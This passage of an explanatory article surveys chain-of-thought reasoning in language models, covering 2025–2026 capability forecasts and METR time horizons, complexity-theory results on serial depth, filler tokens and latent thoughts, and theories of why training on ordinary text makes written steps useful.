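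In later comments, one reader considered that last prediction largely falsified, because models were still bad at combining even two or three facts without writing anything down. Others answered that a model forced to start its answer immediately still gets most hard questions right, and needs visible steps only for the hardest. The multiplication results partly support both views. Most models no longer need written steps for three-digit problems, which GPT-4 often got wrong in 2023, but models can still solve far harder multiplication problems with written steps than without them.

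Habryka's prediction about faithfulness is harder to grade because higher scores can't show whether it was right. Testing it requires changing what a model reads or writes and checking whether its answer changes.

### Cotra's 24 hours

By 2026 forecasters had moved from asking whether agents worked to asking how long a task they could finish. METR, a nonprofit that began as the evaluation team Christiano was writing about, measures this with a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of five hours means an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert five hours.

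On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, predicted that AI models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. She put about a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and the same on more than 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On March 5, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

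The 12-hour estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that METR expected to take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Those lengths were often estimates too. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported that it had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

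Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that its main result is a time horizon of about a work week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. A work week is roughly 40 hours, so Cotra's January forecast was too low. Her March guess may turn out too high, because at that rate 40 hours in late November would grow to only about 50 by New Year.

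These hour figures are too imprecise to settle whether the forecast was right. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so forty hours could be as little as 17 or as much as 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so it is a better test of the forecast. Cotra had assumed a little less than two doublings a year, plus some allowance for a faster recent trend, and the actual pace was over three.

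Agents improved faster than Cotra expected, but it is hard to say whether bigger models, better training or better harnesses caused the difference. Every time horizon is measured on a model running in a harness, and the trend she extrapolated already included improvements in both models and harnesses.

### The forecasts that came true

A list of famous surprises gives a skewed picture because people remember the predictions that failed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a whole survey of forecasts. The table shows the median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research.

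| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

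These forecasters expected enormous progress and were mostly close. They were too optimistic about software repairs and too pessimistic about cybersecurity and computer use. They had already seen a reasoning model, unlike the people who forecast MATH in 2021, which may be why they did so much better. It is easier to extend a trend than to foresee a new method that will change it, though two sets of forecasts are thin evidence for a general rule.

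Some optimistic forecasts also did not come true. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. No OpenAI reasoning model solved one that year.

Cotra's other predictions for 2026 had mixed results too. In August, she reviewed ten of them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in video and everyday logistics. She had given it a 20% chance of organizing a wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year, and it was still far from doing so.

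## What can a model compute by writing steps that it cannot compute in one pass?

Much of the disagreement about chain-of-thought reasoning concerned how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Computer scientists have proved theorems about which problems a transformer could solve with and without written steps if its parameters could take any values. The answer depends mostly on serial depth, the number of operations the model can perform one after another.

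### Serial depth

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from the current token and earlier ones, then does calculations on the result. Each layer after the first needs the output of the one before it, so a network with L layers performs about L operations in a row for each token, however long the question is.

This design makes training fast. As Quanta Magazine explains, each layer can process every word of a training text at the same time, so companies can spread the work over many processors. A model in use writes one token at a time, so it benefits little from this parallel processing, but it still has a fixed number of layers.

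Within a pass, information travels only upward through the layers. The final result can get back to the bottom layer only as a token that the next pass reads. A chain of T written tokens can therefore contain about T times as many operations in a row:

serial depth of one pass ≈ L

serial depth with T written tokens ≈ L × T

A 100-layer network can do 100 operations in sequence in one pass, and up to 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens. A chain of thought uses little of this extra capacity if its steps don't build on earlier ones.

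### Following a ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone shuffles them four times. Each row of the table shows where one shuffle moves the cup in each position, and the last column shows where the ball ends up.

| Shuffle | Cup in 1 goes to | Cup in 2 goes to | Cup in 3 goes to | Cup in 4 goes to | Cup in 5 goes to | Ball is now in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
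| First | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A model that writes steps can output the position after each shuffle, as in "2, 4, 3, 1". For each number, it has to read the last position it wrote, find the next shuffle and look up one entry, which is no harder at the thousandth shuffle than at the first.

A model that answers in one pass has to process all the shuffles within its layers. If it follows the ball one shuffle at a time, each shuffle takes at least one layer, and a long list uses them up. A faster method combines neighboring shuffles in pairs. The first two together move a cup from position 1 to position 4, and the last two together move a cup from position 4 to position 1. The network can compute both combinations at the same time, then join them. It has to compute where the last two shuffles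 send all five cups, because the ball's position after the first two hasn't been computed yet. Four shuffles now take two rounds instead of four, and 1,024 shuffles take ten.

With two cups the problem is much easier. Each shuffle either swaps the cups or leaves them alone, so the network only has to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. The order of the swaps doesn't matter, so a layer can count them all at once. Similar but more complicated methods work for three and four cups. For five or more, nobody has found a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds however long the list is, and most experts believe none exists.

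### Shallow circuits and polynomial time

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, much like the number of layers in a transformer.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. As the input grows, the circuit may become wider but not deeper, and its size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Even multiplication and division of long numbers are in TC⁰.

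The next class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow by a fixed amount each time the input doubles in length. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem, which is in NC¹, is as hard as any problem there. So if fixed-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. The much larger class P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

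Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and that NC¹ is smaller than P, but nobody has proved either. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can follow the ball through every long list of shuffles in one pass.

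### How many steps are enough?

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the most complete account of what written steps add. It treats the number of steps as a function of the input length, n. The middle column of the table gives the approximate number of steps for a 1,000-token input.

| Steps allowed | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
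|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | At most problems that a computer can solve with a very small memory |
| About n | 1,000 | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the five cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Varies | Exactly the problems in P |

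Writing only a few steps adds little to what a model can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a problem for which a number of steps logarithmic in the input length would be useful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If each step is a yes or a no, ten steps can produce only 1,024 different chains. A wide enough circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every step follows from the previous ones. With 1,000 steps, the number of possible chains has about 300 digits, and no circuit of reasonable size can check them all.

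Merrill and Sabharwal showed that longer chains help by designing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token in the chain records one move of the head and the symbol it wrote. The transformer adds up the past moves to find the head's current position, then looks back for the last token that wrote there to find the symbol on the tape.

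The lookup is difficult because attention computes averages. After i tokens, the network has q/i instead of the location q, and it can't directly compare this with a value computed at an earlier token, where the divisor was different. But the network can also compute 1/i. Merrill and Sabharwal put both numbers into the vector (q/i, 1/i, −q/i, −1/i) and scale it to length 1. This cancels the i, so two tokens get the same vector exactly when they refer to the same location.

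If TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that a transformer can solve with about t written tokens, their main result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

apart from some logarithmic factors on the right. The transformer needs no more steps than the Turing machine, and the machine needs at most about the square of the transformer's steps, since each pass looks back at all the earlier tokens. The construction on the left uses a slightly idealized transformer. For example, its attention weighs all the best-matching tokens equally and ignores the rest.

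There is also no length beyond which further steps stop adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for chains at least as long as the input, even slightly faster growth in length makes new problems solvable, so n^1.01 steps can solve something that n steps cannot. Their proof adds blank symbols to the end of the input to show that if n^1.01 steps added nothing to n, then n^1.02 would add nothing to n^1.01, and so on. This would eventually contradict a 1965 theorem that computers with enough extra time can solve more problems. The proof therefore needs no unproved conjecture, unlike the usual limits on a single pass.

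### Gates, equations and tables

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by having the transformer imitate a circuit instead of a Turing machine. Each written token is the output of one gate. To compute "x₂ and not x₁", for example, the model first writes the value of "not x₁", then reads it back along with x₂ and writes the answer. A transformer that writes T tokens can therefore evaluate any circuit with T gates, however deep, because each gate's value is read back at the bottom layer and the next gate can use all the layers again. One weakness of the theorem is that it allows a different network for each input length, while a real model must handle all lengths with the same parameters.

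In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied school mathematics, which is closer than Turing machines and circuits to the problems people give chatbots. Their two tasks were evaluating expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, they did the arithmetic modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

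They proved that, assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a network of fixed depth cannot solve either kind of problem in one pass for all input lengths unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. With written steps, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, whatever their length. The steps are the ones a student would write, such as replacing one operation in an expression with its result and copying the rest.

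Feng and colleagues also covered dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. For example, it can find the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. Each entry in the table depends on a few earlier entries, so a model can write the entries in order and read back the ones it needs. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant size can do this for a broad class of dynamic programming problems.

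### Do trained networks behave this way?

The theorems say that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Both groups therefore trained small transformers on examples.

Feng and colleagues trained networks on four tasks, using a million examples for each version of a task. Three-layer networks trained on written steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks, including equations in five variables that took about 500 tokens to solve. Networks trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers, and did worse as the problems got longer. Networks trained on written steps still scored above 95% on arithmetic when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a wrong token.

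Written steps also give the network more to learn from, since it sees every intermediate result during training instead of only the answers. That alone could explain why they help, even if serial depth doesn't matter. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained some of their models on "hints". In the cup problem, such a model would learn to output the ball's position after each shuffle as it read the list, but could never read those outputs back. It got the same information in training as a model with written steps, without the extra depth.

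The hints helped a little, but much less than written steps did on the problems that the theory identifies as serial. One task was to combine permutations of five items, which is the cup problem in mathematical form. Only the models that read back their own steps did well. Models that answered directly usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Another task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping the remainder each time. With written steps, a single-layer network could do it perfectly.

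Shallow models with hints did reasonably well on moderately long inputs for addition modulo 7, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter. This also fits the theory, since the task is in TC⁰. But models that wrote out steps did much better on long inputs, so written steps help even where a shallow circuit would be enough in principle.

Larger language models show a similar pattern. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of research on how models reason internally, describes a comparison across 20 benchmarks in which step-by-step prompting helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks it helped much less or made results worse. One would expect this if written steps mainly provide serial depth, but also if the training text contained more worked solutions in mathematics than in other subjects.

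### Limits of the theorems

The theorems don't fully explain the limits of real models, as multiplication shows. Multiplication lies in TC⁰, and Li and colleagues proved that a wide enough transformer of fixed depth can compute anything in that class. A network should therefore exist that multiplies long numbers in one pass. Yet even frontier models cannot multiply two five-digit numbers without writing anything down. The conjectured limit on fixed-depth circuits can't explain this failure. Real networks may be too small, or they may not have learned the parallel method in training.

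The same doubt applies to the cups. A network that combined shuffles in pairs, with one round per layer, could follow a ball through 4,096 shuffles in 12 layers. It might need more than one layer per round, but a deep network should still manage a fairly long list. If a deep network fails on a short list, it probably learned a worse method or none at all.

This problem arises because the theorems hold the depth fixed and let the input grow without limit. They show that the network must get at least one input wrong at some length, but they don't identify that length. The computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine that a model might still handle special cases of a problem well, and people may mostly ask about those.

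The one-pass limit relies on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but Li and colleagues found a version that doesn't need it. If the numbers inside the network have a fixed precision, as the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers in real models do, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. This is the same as the two-cup problem, so at fixed precision a single pass fails even with two cups once the input is long enough. Again, the theorem does not give the length at which this happens, and one-layer transformers have learned the task well in practice.

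### Steps inside the layers

A model can do some step-by-step reasoning in a single pass. For example, to properly answer which city is the capital of the country where Mozart was born, it has to identify Austria and then recall Vienna. Pan and colleagues report that researchers who examined models' internal activity on such questions found that early layers often identify the linking fact and later layers use it.

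Sometimes the first step finishes too late, and not enough layers remain for the second. Researchers corrected some of the resulting mistakes by copying a result from a later layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the network again. The models' knowledge had not changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that real models run out of layers.

Correct answers can make this ability look stronger than it is. Mozart spent much of his career in Vienna, so a model might connect the two names without identifying Austria. In a 2025 experiment that Pan and colleagues describe, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts were unavailable. They also report that the amount of training data needed to learn these unwritten chains grows exponentially with the number of steps, though training on easier questions first reduces it a lot. So a network with enough layers for a long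 chain of reasoning may still never learn to use them for one.

### Filler tokens

When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write a row of dots, the model got extra forward passes without any meaningful text, and its performance did not improve. Li and colleagues argue that the theory predicts this. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no results back to the bottom layer. The extra passes add parallel computation but leave the serial depth at about L.

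Extra parallel computation can still help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained transformers to use filler tokens to solve two algorithmic problems that the same kind of network could not solve by answering immediately. Training was difficult and worked only with carefully designed examples. Filler tokens can therefore help a model that has learned to use them when a problem splits into many independent parts, such as checking every combination of numbers in a list. They can't replace written steps when each step needs the result of the previous one.

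### Depth without text

The theorems require the model to feed results back into its first layer, but those results do not have to be in words.

One alternative is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. With R loops through all L layers, the serial depth of each token rises from L to L × R. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this technique (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth of a pass is a small gain compared with a chain of thought, which can multiply serial depth by thousands. If the number of loops is fixed, the network also remains inside TC⁰, because its depth doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

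The model can also feed back a vector, a list of numbers from its top layer, instead of choosing a word. Researchers call these vectors continuous or latent thoughts. Like written tokens, they add depth one pass at a time, but each can carry much more information than a word. They are difficult to train because no existing text shows what a good vector looks like.

In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models on progressively harder problems, giving them the correct answers but no examples of intermediate steps. The models learned useful continuous thoughts for multi-digit addition and for determining whether two points in a network are connected. They matched or outperformed models whose training included the intermediate steps. The tasks are small and artificial, but the results show that a model can gain serial depth without writing intermediate steps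 that a person could read.

### One-pass ability is rising

Models can also get better at answering immediately without any new way of feeding results back, as they have at three-digit multiplication. Much of this improvement seems to come from better prediction of ordinary text, which is usually measured by log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln P over the tokens of a text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

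Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some architectural changes also help. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence of the same strong correlation from several sources.

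Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that. If the correlation holds, one-pass ability is probably rising faster too, though results on one company's code may not apply to other kinds of problems.

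This weakens the claim that models need text to reason. Earlier models needed written steps for many problems that a single pass could have solved, because they hadn't learned to solve them that way. The multiplication and cup examples suggest that training still has a lot of room to find better parallel methods within the same number of layers.

A better-trained network of the same depth can do more steps before it has to write something down, but if the theory is right, it will still need some kind of feedback to solve a long enough serial problem. A model that can do more in one pass can also do more in each pass of a chain of thought. If a task takes 2,000 dependent steps, a model that can do two steps per pass has to write down about 1,000 intermediate results, and one that can do 20 has to write down about 100.

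## Why does training on ordinary text make written steps useful?

The theorems about serial depth don't explain how learning to predict the next word of ordinary text gives a model parameters that make its written steps useful. Serial depth also does little to explain why steps help with questions that need only two or three of them, since a deep network has plenty of layers for that. Several groups of researchers have looked for an explanation in the training data.

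### Facts that rarely appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests that a chain of thought improves answers, even though it brings in no new facts, because training text is local, with each document covering a few closely related things. The paper's example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a country's page seldom describes the climate of its capital. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can continue from "Paris", a word that often appears near a description of the city's climate.

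The same idea works with numbers. Suppose the training text often mentions A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. When A is true, B is true 90% of the time. C is true 90% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when it isn't, and A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not B | A) × P(C | not B) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Every number on the right describes a pair that the text covers. The text doesn't cover A and C together, so a model that has to go straight from A to C may fall back on the base rate, which is how often C is true in general. If B is true half the time overall, the base rate of C is 50%.

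The 82% is an average over many chains. In any single chain, the model writes either "B" or "not B", then gives C a probability of 90% or 10%. This is one reason to sample several chains and combine them.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a line, where the training data shows only neighboring pairs. Their idealized learner fits the data but also pulls its probabilities somewhat toward even, so it gives 50% for any yes-or-no pair it has never seen. Stepping through the neighbors always gets closer to the truth than this direct estimate, even though each link is slightly off. If the learner put each 90% at 86% and each 10% at 14%, its two-step estimate would be 76%, which is much closer than 50% to the true value of 82%.

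They then trained small transformers from scratch on data from ten artificial networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another. Each training sample listed the values of variables from one neighborhood of a network. In each network, they kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing together in any sample. After training, they gave the model the value of one variable in such a pair and compared its predicted probability for the other variable's value with the true probability.

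Writing out other variables before answering helped only when the training samples covered variables that influenced each other. It made little difference when each sample contained nearly all the variables, and it didn't help when the samples were grouped by a different network, so that the variables in each had little to do with one another. Steps through irrelevant variables didn't help either. The model chose its own steps about as well as the researchers did, although 30% of its chains missed part of the connection. For pairs of variables that appeared together in training, its direct answers were almost perfect, so steps were unnecessary.

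The models trained on mismatched neighborhoods stayed close to base rates when they answered directly. The models trained on the correct neighborhoods strayed further from base rates, so the 50% in the example is an extreme case.

A model that trained on local data and wrote out steps matched the true probabilities closely after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that answered directly needed over three times as much training to do as well, even though its training data included the pairs that never appeared together in the first model's data.

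These worlds consisted of yes-or-no variables, and the researchers thought their results applied best to prompts without worked examples, like Kojima's. Pan and colleagues describe related research, which found that real text often contains too few facts derived from other facts for a model to learn to combine facts in a single pass. Adding artificial examples can fix this.

### One hard function or several easy ones

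Locality can't be the whole explanation, because steps also help on tasks where the training data pairs every question with its answer. The standard example is parity. The input is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, but only k of them count, and the learner isn't told which. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. (In the two-cup problem every shuffle counts, so there is nothing to find.)

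Suppose the first, second and fourth of five bits count. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the answer is 0, because two of those three bits are 1s. A worked solution gives the running result after each bit that counts, which is 0, then 1, then 0.

A learner that sees only final answers gets no credit for being partly right. If three bits determine the answer and the learner has found two of them, its guesses are still no better than chance. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits from 30, and about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 from 100. When the training data includes the running results, each one depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so the learner can find the bits one at a time, with at most 100 candidates for each.

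Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, proved that a one-layer transformer can represent such functions in one pass, so the obstacle is learning them. Without written steps, a network that has limited memory and goes through the data a fixed number of times needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. With written steps, the number grows roughly in proportion to n. In their experiments on 100 bits, networks that saw only answers used up their allotted examples without learning the task once the answer depended on four bits. Networks that saw the steps could learn it even when the answer depended on all 100, and each token they wrote drew mainly on the one input bit it needed.

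Repeating the training examples narrows the gap between learning with written steps and learning from answers alone. On a task where the answer depended on six of 20 input bits, most networks learned from answers alone after up to 1,000 passes over the same 10,000 examples. With steps, five passes were enough. Oddly, a network that learned from 50,000 repeated examples failed when trained on a million.

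*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows why training on answers alone works poorly for parity, the task of determining whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Training computes almost the same parameter update whichever bits are in the subset, so tiny inaccuracies can hide the difference. When the training data includes the correct steps, the paper's simplified transformer can learn the task in a single update.

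That result depends on giving the model the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one. When Kim and Suzuki made a model build on its own steps instead, mistakes in early steps spoiled later ones. On 64-bit inputs where only 32 bits affected the answer, the model got better at the steps but never at the final answer. It succeeded once they added a check that discarded any work based on uninformative earlier steps. Ordinary pretraining avoids this problem because the model predicts each word from the real text before it rather than from its own guesses, so it can learn each step of a worked solution separately.

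Parity is hard to learn with this kind of training, but ordinary algebra can identify the bits that matter from about as many examples as there are bits.

### What visible steps save in general

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, extended the comparison beyond parity. In their theory one fixed rule produces every token, and the learner has to predict the last of T tokens. It trains either on questions and final answers or on whole chains. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which some rule in the set fits every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a given accuracy, the number of training examples that is enough grows at most in proportion to

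final answers only: d × T

whole chains: d × log T

For a chain of 1,000 tokens, T is 1,000 but log T is only about 10. Each chain is so informative because it shows the same rule applied 1,000 times, once per token. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for some sets of rules, learning from final answers does take a number of examples proportional to T.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later showed that when the chains are visible, the number of examples required need not depend on chain length, even logarithmically. With only the answers, that number can grow with chain length at almost any rate, from not at all to proportionally, depending on the set of rules.

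Seeing the steps doesn't always reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee on that number is the same with or without the steps if there are finitely many possible rules, as there are for a network whose parameters have a fixed number of digits. But the steps can still greatly reduce computation. A learner that sees the whole chain can test a candidate rule one token at a time, while one that sees only the answer has to find a rule whose hidden steps lead to it, which can take impractically long.

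*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) describes an extreme case of how written steps can make a tiny network both powerful and easy to train. A single artificial neuron that repeatedly takes its own output as input can simulate a whole feedforward circuit, and a learner can still find the neuron's settings efficiently from example chains.

### Worked solutions in the training text

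The results about parity and visible chains assume that somebody supplies the steps. Textbooks and homework forums supply many, so a model trained on such text learns to continue some questions with written steps and others with a bare answer. On this view, a prompt selects a kind of writing the model has already learned rather than teaching it to reason.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version. They treat each document as the product of a hidden task θ, which stands for what the writer is trying to do. A model that has learned the text well predicts

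P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(θ | prompt) × P(next word | prompt, θ)

where the sum runs over all tasks. The prompt leaves the parameters alone but changes which tasks are probable. To take invented numbers, suppose that one in 20 texts with a certain kind of question goes on to a worked solution, and the rest give only an answer. If the phrase "Let's think step by step" is 100 times as common before worked solutions, adding it raises the chance of getting one from 5% to 84%.

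Examples in the prompt can narrow down the task further, though a few may not be enough if another reading of the prompt was much more common in training. Jiao and colleagues also argue that worked examples show the model a way to divide the problem. The training text then needn't contain a solution to a similar problem, as long as the model has mastered the parts. They argue that extra depth alone doesn't explain the benefit, because a model with enough depth may still fail to identify which task to perform.

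The selection view explains why Kojima's single sentence could help so much. It also fits Pan and colleagues' description of models that still reach correct answers when the worked examples contain invalid reasoning, provided the prompt keeps a coherent structure. If the examples were teaching a method, bad ones should do more damage. Step-by-step prompts also made models do worse on some psychological tests where deliberation makes people do worse. Imitation would explain that, although the models may have failed for a different reason than people do.

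Reasoning models start by copying people, but reinforcement learning then rewards chains of thought that lead to correct answers, whether or not a person would write them.

### Repeated steps

A chain of thought helps with some multi-step tasks more than others. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) offer an explanation in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* that covers prompts with worked examples. They represent reasoning as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one and the rule for that step. Their simplified model counts which state follows which in the examples and picks the most common outcome.

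If all T steps use the same rule, each worked example shows that rule T times, so the prompt needs only about 1/T as many examples. This reduction can disappear when every step uses a different rule, because each example then shows each rule only once. Joshi's argument about one rule producing every token is similar, but its examples are in the training data rather than the prompt.

Random variation in the steps also matters. In the example with A, B and C, each step has one outcome with 90% probability and another with 10%, a gap of 0.8. After two steps the probabilities are 82% and 18%, a gap of 0.64, and after ten steps the gap would be about 0.11. The number of observations needed to tell which outcome is more common grows as 1/gap². Finding the more common outcome from the final results of ten-step chains therefore takes about 55 times as many observations as for a single step.

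Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a language model two-step puzzles. One rule, for example, added 1 with a probability of 80% and otherwise subtracted 2. Written steps helped more when both parts of a puzzle used the same rule, and their relative advantage grew with randomness. The researchers also asked for cities by rank, such as the third-largest city in the second-largest state. Steps helped more when the question ranked cities and states by the same measure, either population or area, than when it mixed the two. Two-step problems can't show whether the saving grows in proportion to length.

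### When further steps make the answer worse

A longer chain can also make a good answer worse. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) works out when this happens in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to find the hidden coefficients of a linear equation from examples in the prompt. In pretraining, a one-layer network learns to estimate them in one step. At test time, it repeats that step, adding each estimate to its input.

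The outcome depends on how many tasks the network saw in pretraining and how many examples the prompt contains, both relative to the number of coefficients.

| Pretraining tasks | Examples in the prompt | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Any number | The error can fall at first but eventually grows |
| Enough | Fewer than the coefficients | The error levels off above zero |
| Enough | More than the coefficients | The error shrinks exponentially toward zero |

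Exactly at the threshold between too few tasks and enough, the error can still shrink to zero, but much more slowly. In Takanami and Pehlevan's formula, the threshold is 3.5 pretraining tasks per coefficient when the training data is noise-free and there are twice as many examples as coefficients.

The error grows because every step applies the same imperfect correction. A poorly trained network may shrink most of the error at each step but slightly enlarge one small part, which after enough steps makes up most of the error. More varied pretraining delays this. Close to the threshold, halving the remaining distance to it doubles the best number of steps.

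The error levels off because the prompt contains too little information. With unlimited pretraining tasks but only half as many examples in the prompt as coefficients, half of the original squared error remains no matter how long the network continues.

More flexible networks behaved broadly the same way over 20 steps. But each "thought" here is a list of numbers, and the network repeats one operation. A language model can detect a mistake or try another method, so the thresholds don't apply to it.

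### Problems unlike the training data

If written steps are useful because of the training data, the steps should fail on problems that differ too much from that data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a direct test. The researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then varied the type of task, the length of the reasoning and the format of the question. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" on problems outside the range that the training data covers.

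Pan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Blocksworld. Worked examples in the prompt helped only when they closely resembled the test problems, and the gains faded quickly as the problems became more complex than the examples.

Results from DataAlchemy may not fully apply to large language models, because a small model trained on a few artificial tasks has little to combine when given a new one. A large model has been trained on text describing a vast number of procedures and might assemble a suitable one from parts. In Corrêa's planning tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well with random strings as with ordinary names, which suggests its performance was not brittle. But nobody outside Google knows what its training covered, so those tasks may not have been far outside it.

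The same doubt applies to the more favorable experiments, because the networks that learned parity and those that stepped through neighboring variables were also small and trained on artificial data.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once. A model might answer the question about France in two steps because people write that way, and get it right because its training text links France to Paris and Paris to a climate. But the explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one thing at a time.

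| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Locality | Steps stop helping with a question once the training text often mentions its two ends together. |
| Sample efficiency | Steps help even when question-and-answer pairs are plentiful and one pass could solve the problem, but enough training on answers alone can close the gap. |
| Imitation | A change of wording can switch the benefit on or off while the problem stays the same. |
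| Repeated steps (Wang and colleagues) | With worked examples in the prompt, chains that repeat one kind of step gain more than equally long chains that mix several. |
| Repeated correction (Takanami and Pehlevan) | The best number of steps rises with the variety of tasks in pretraining. |

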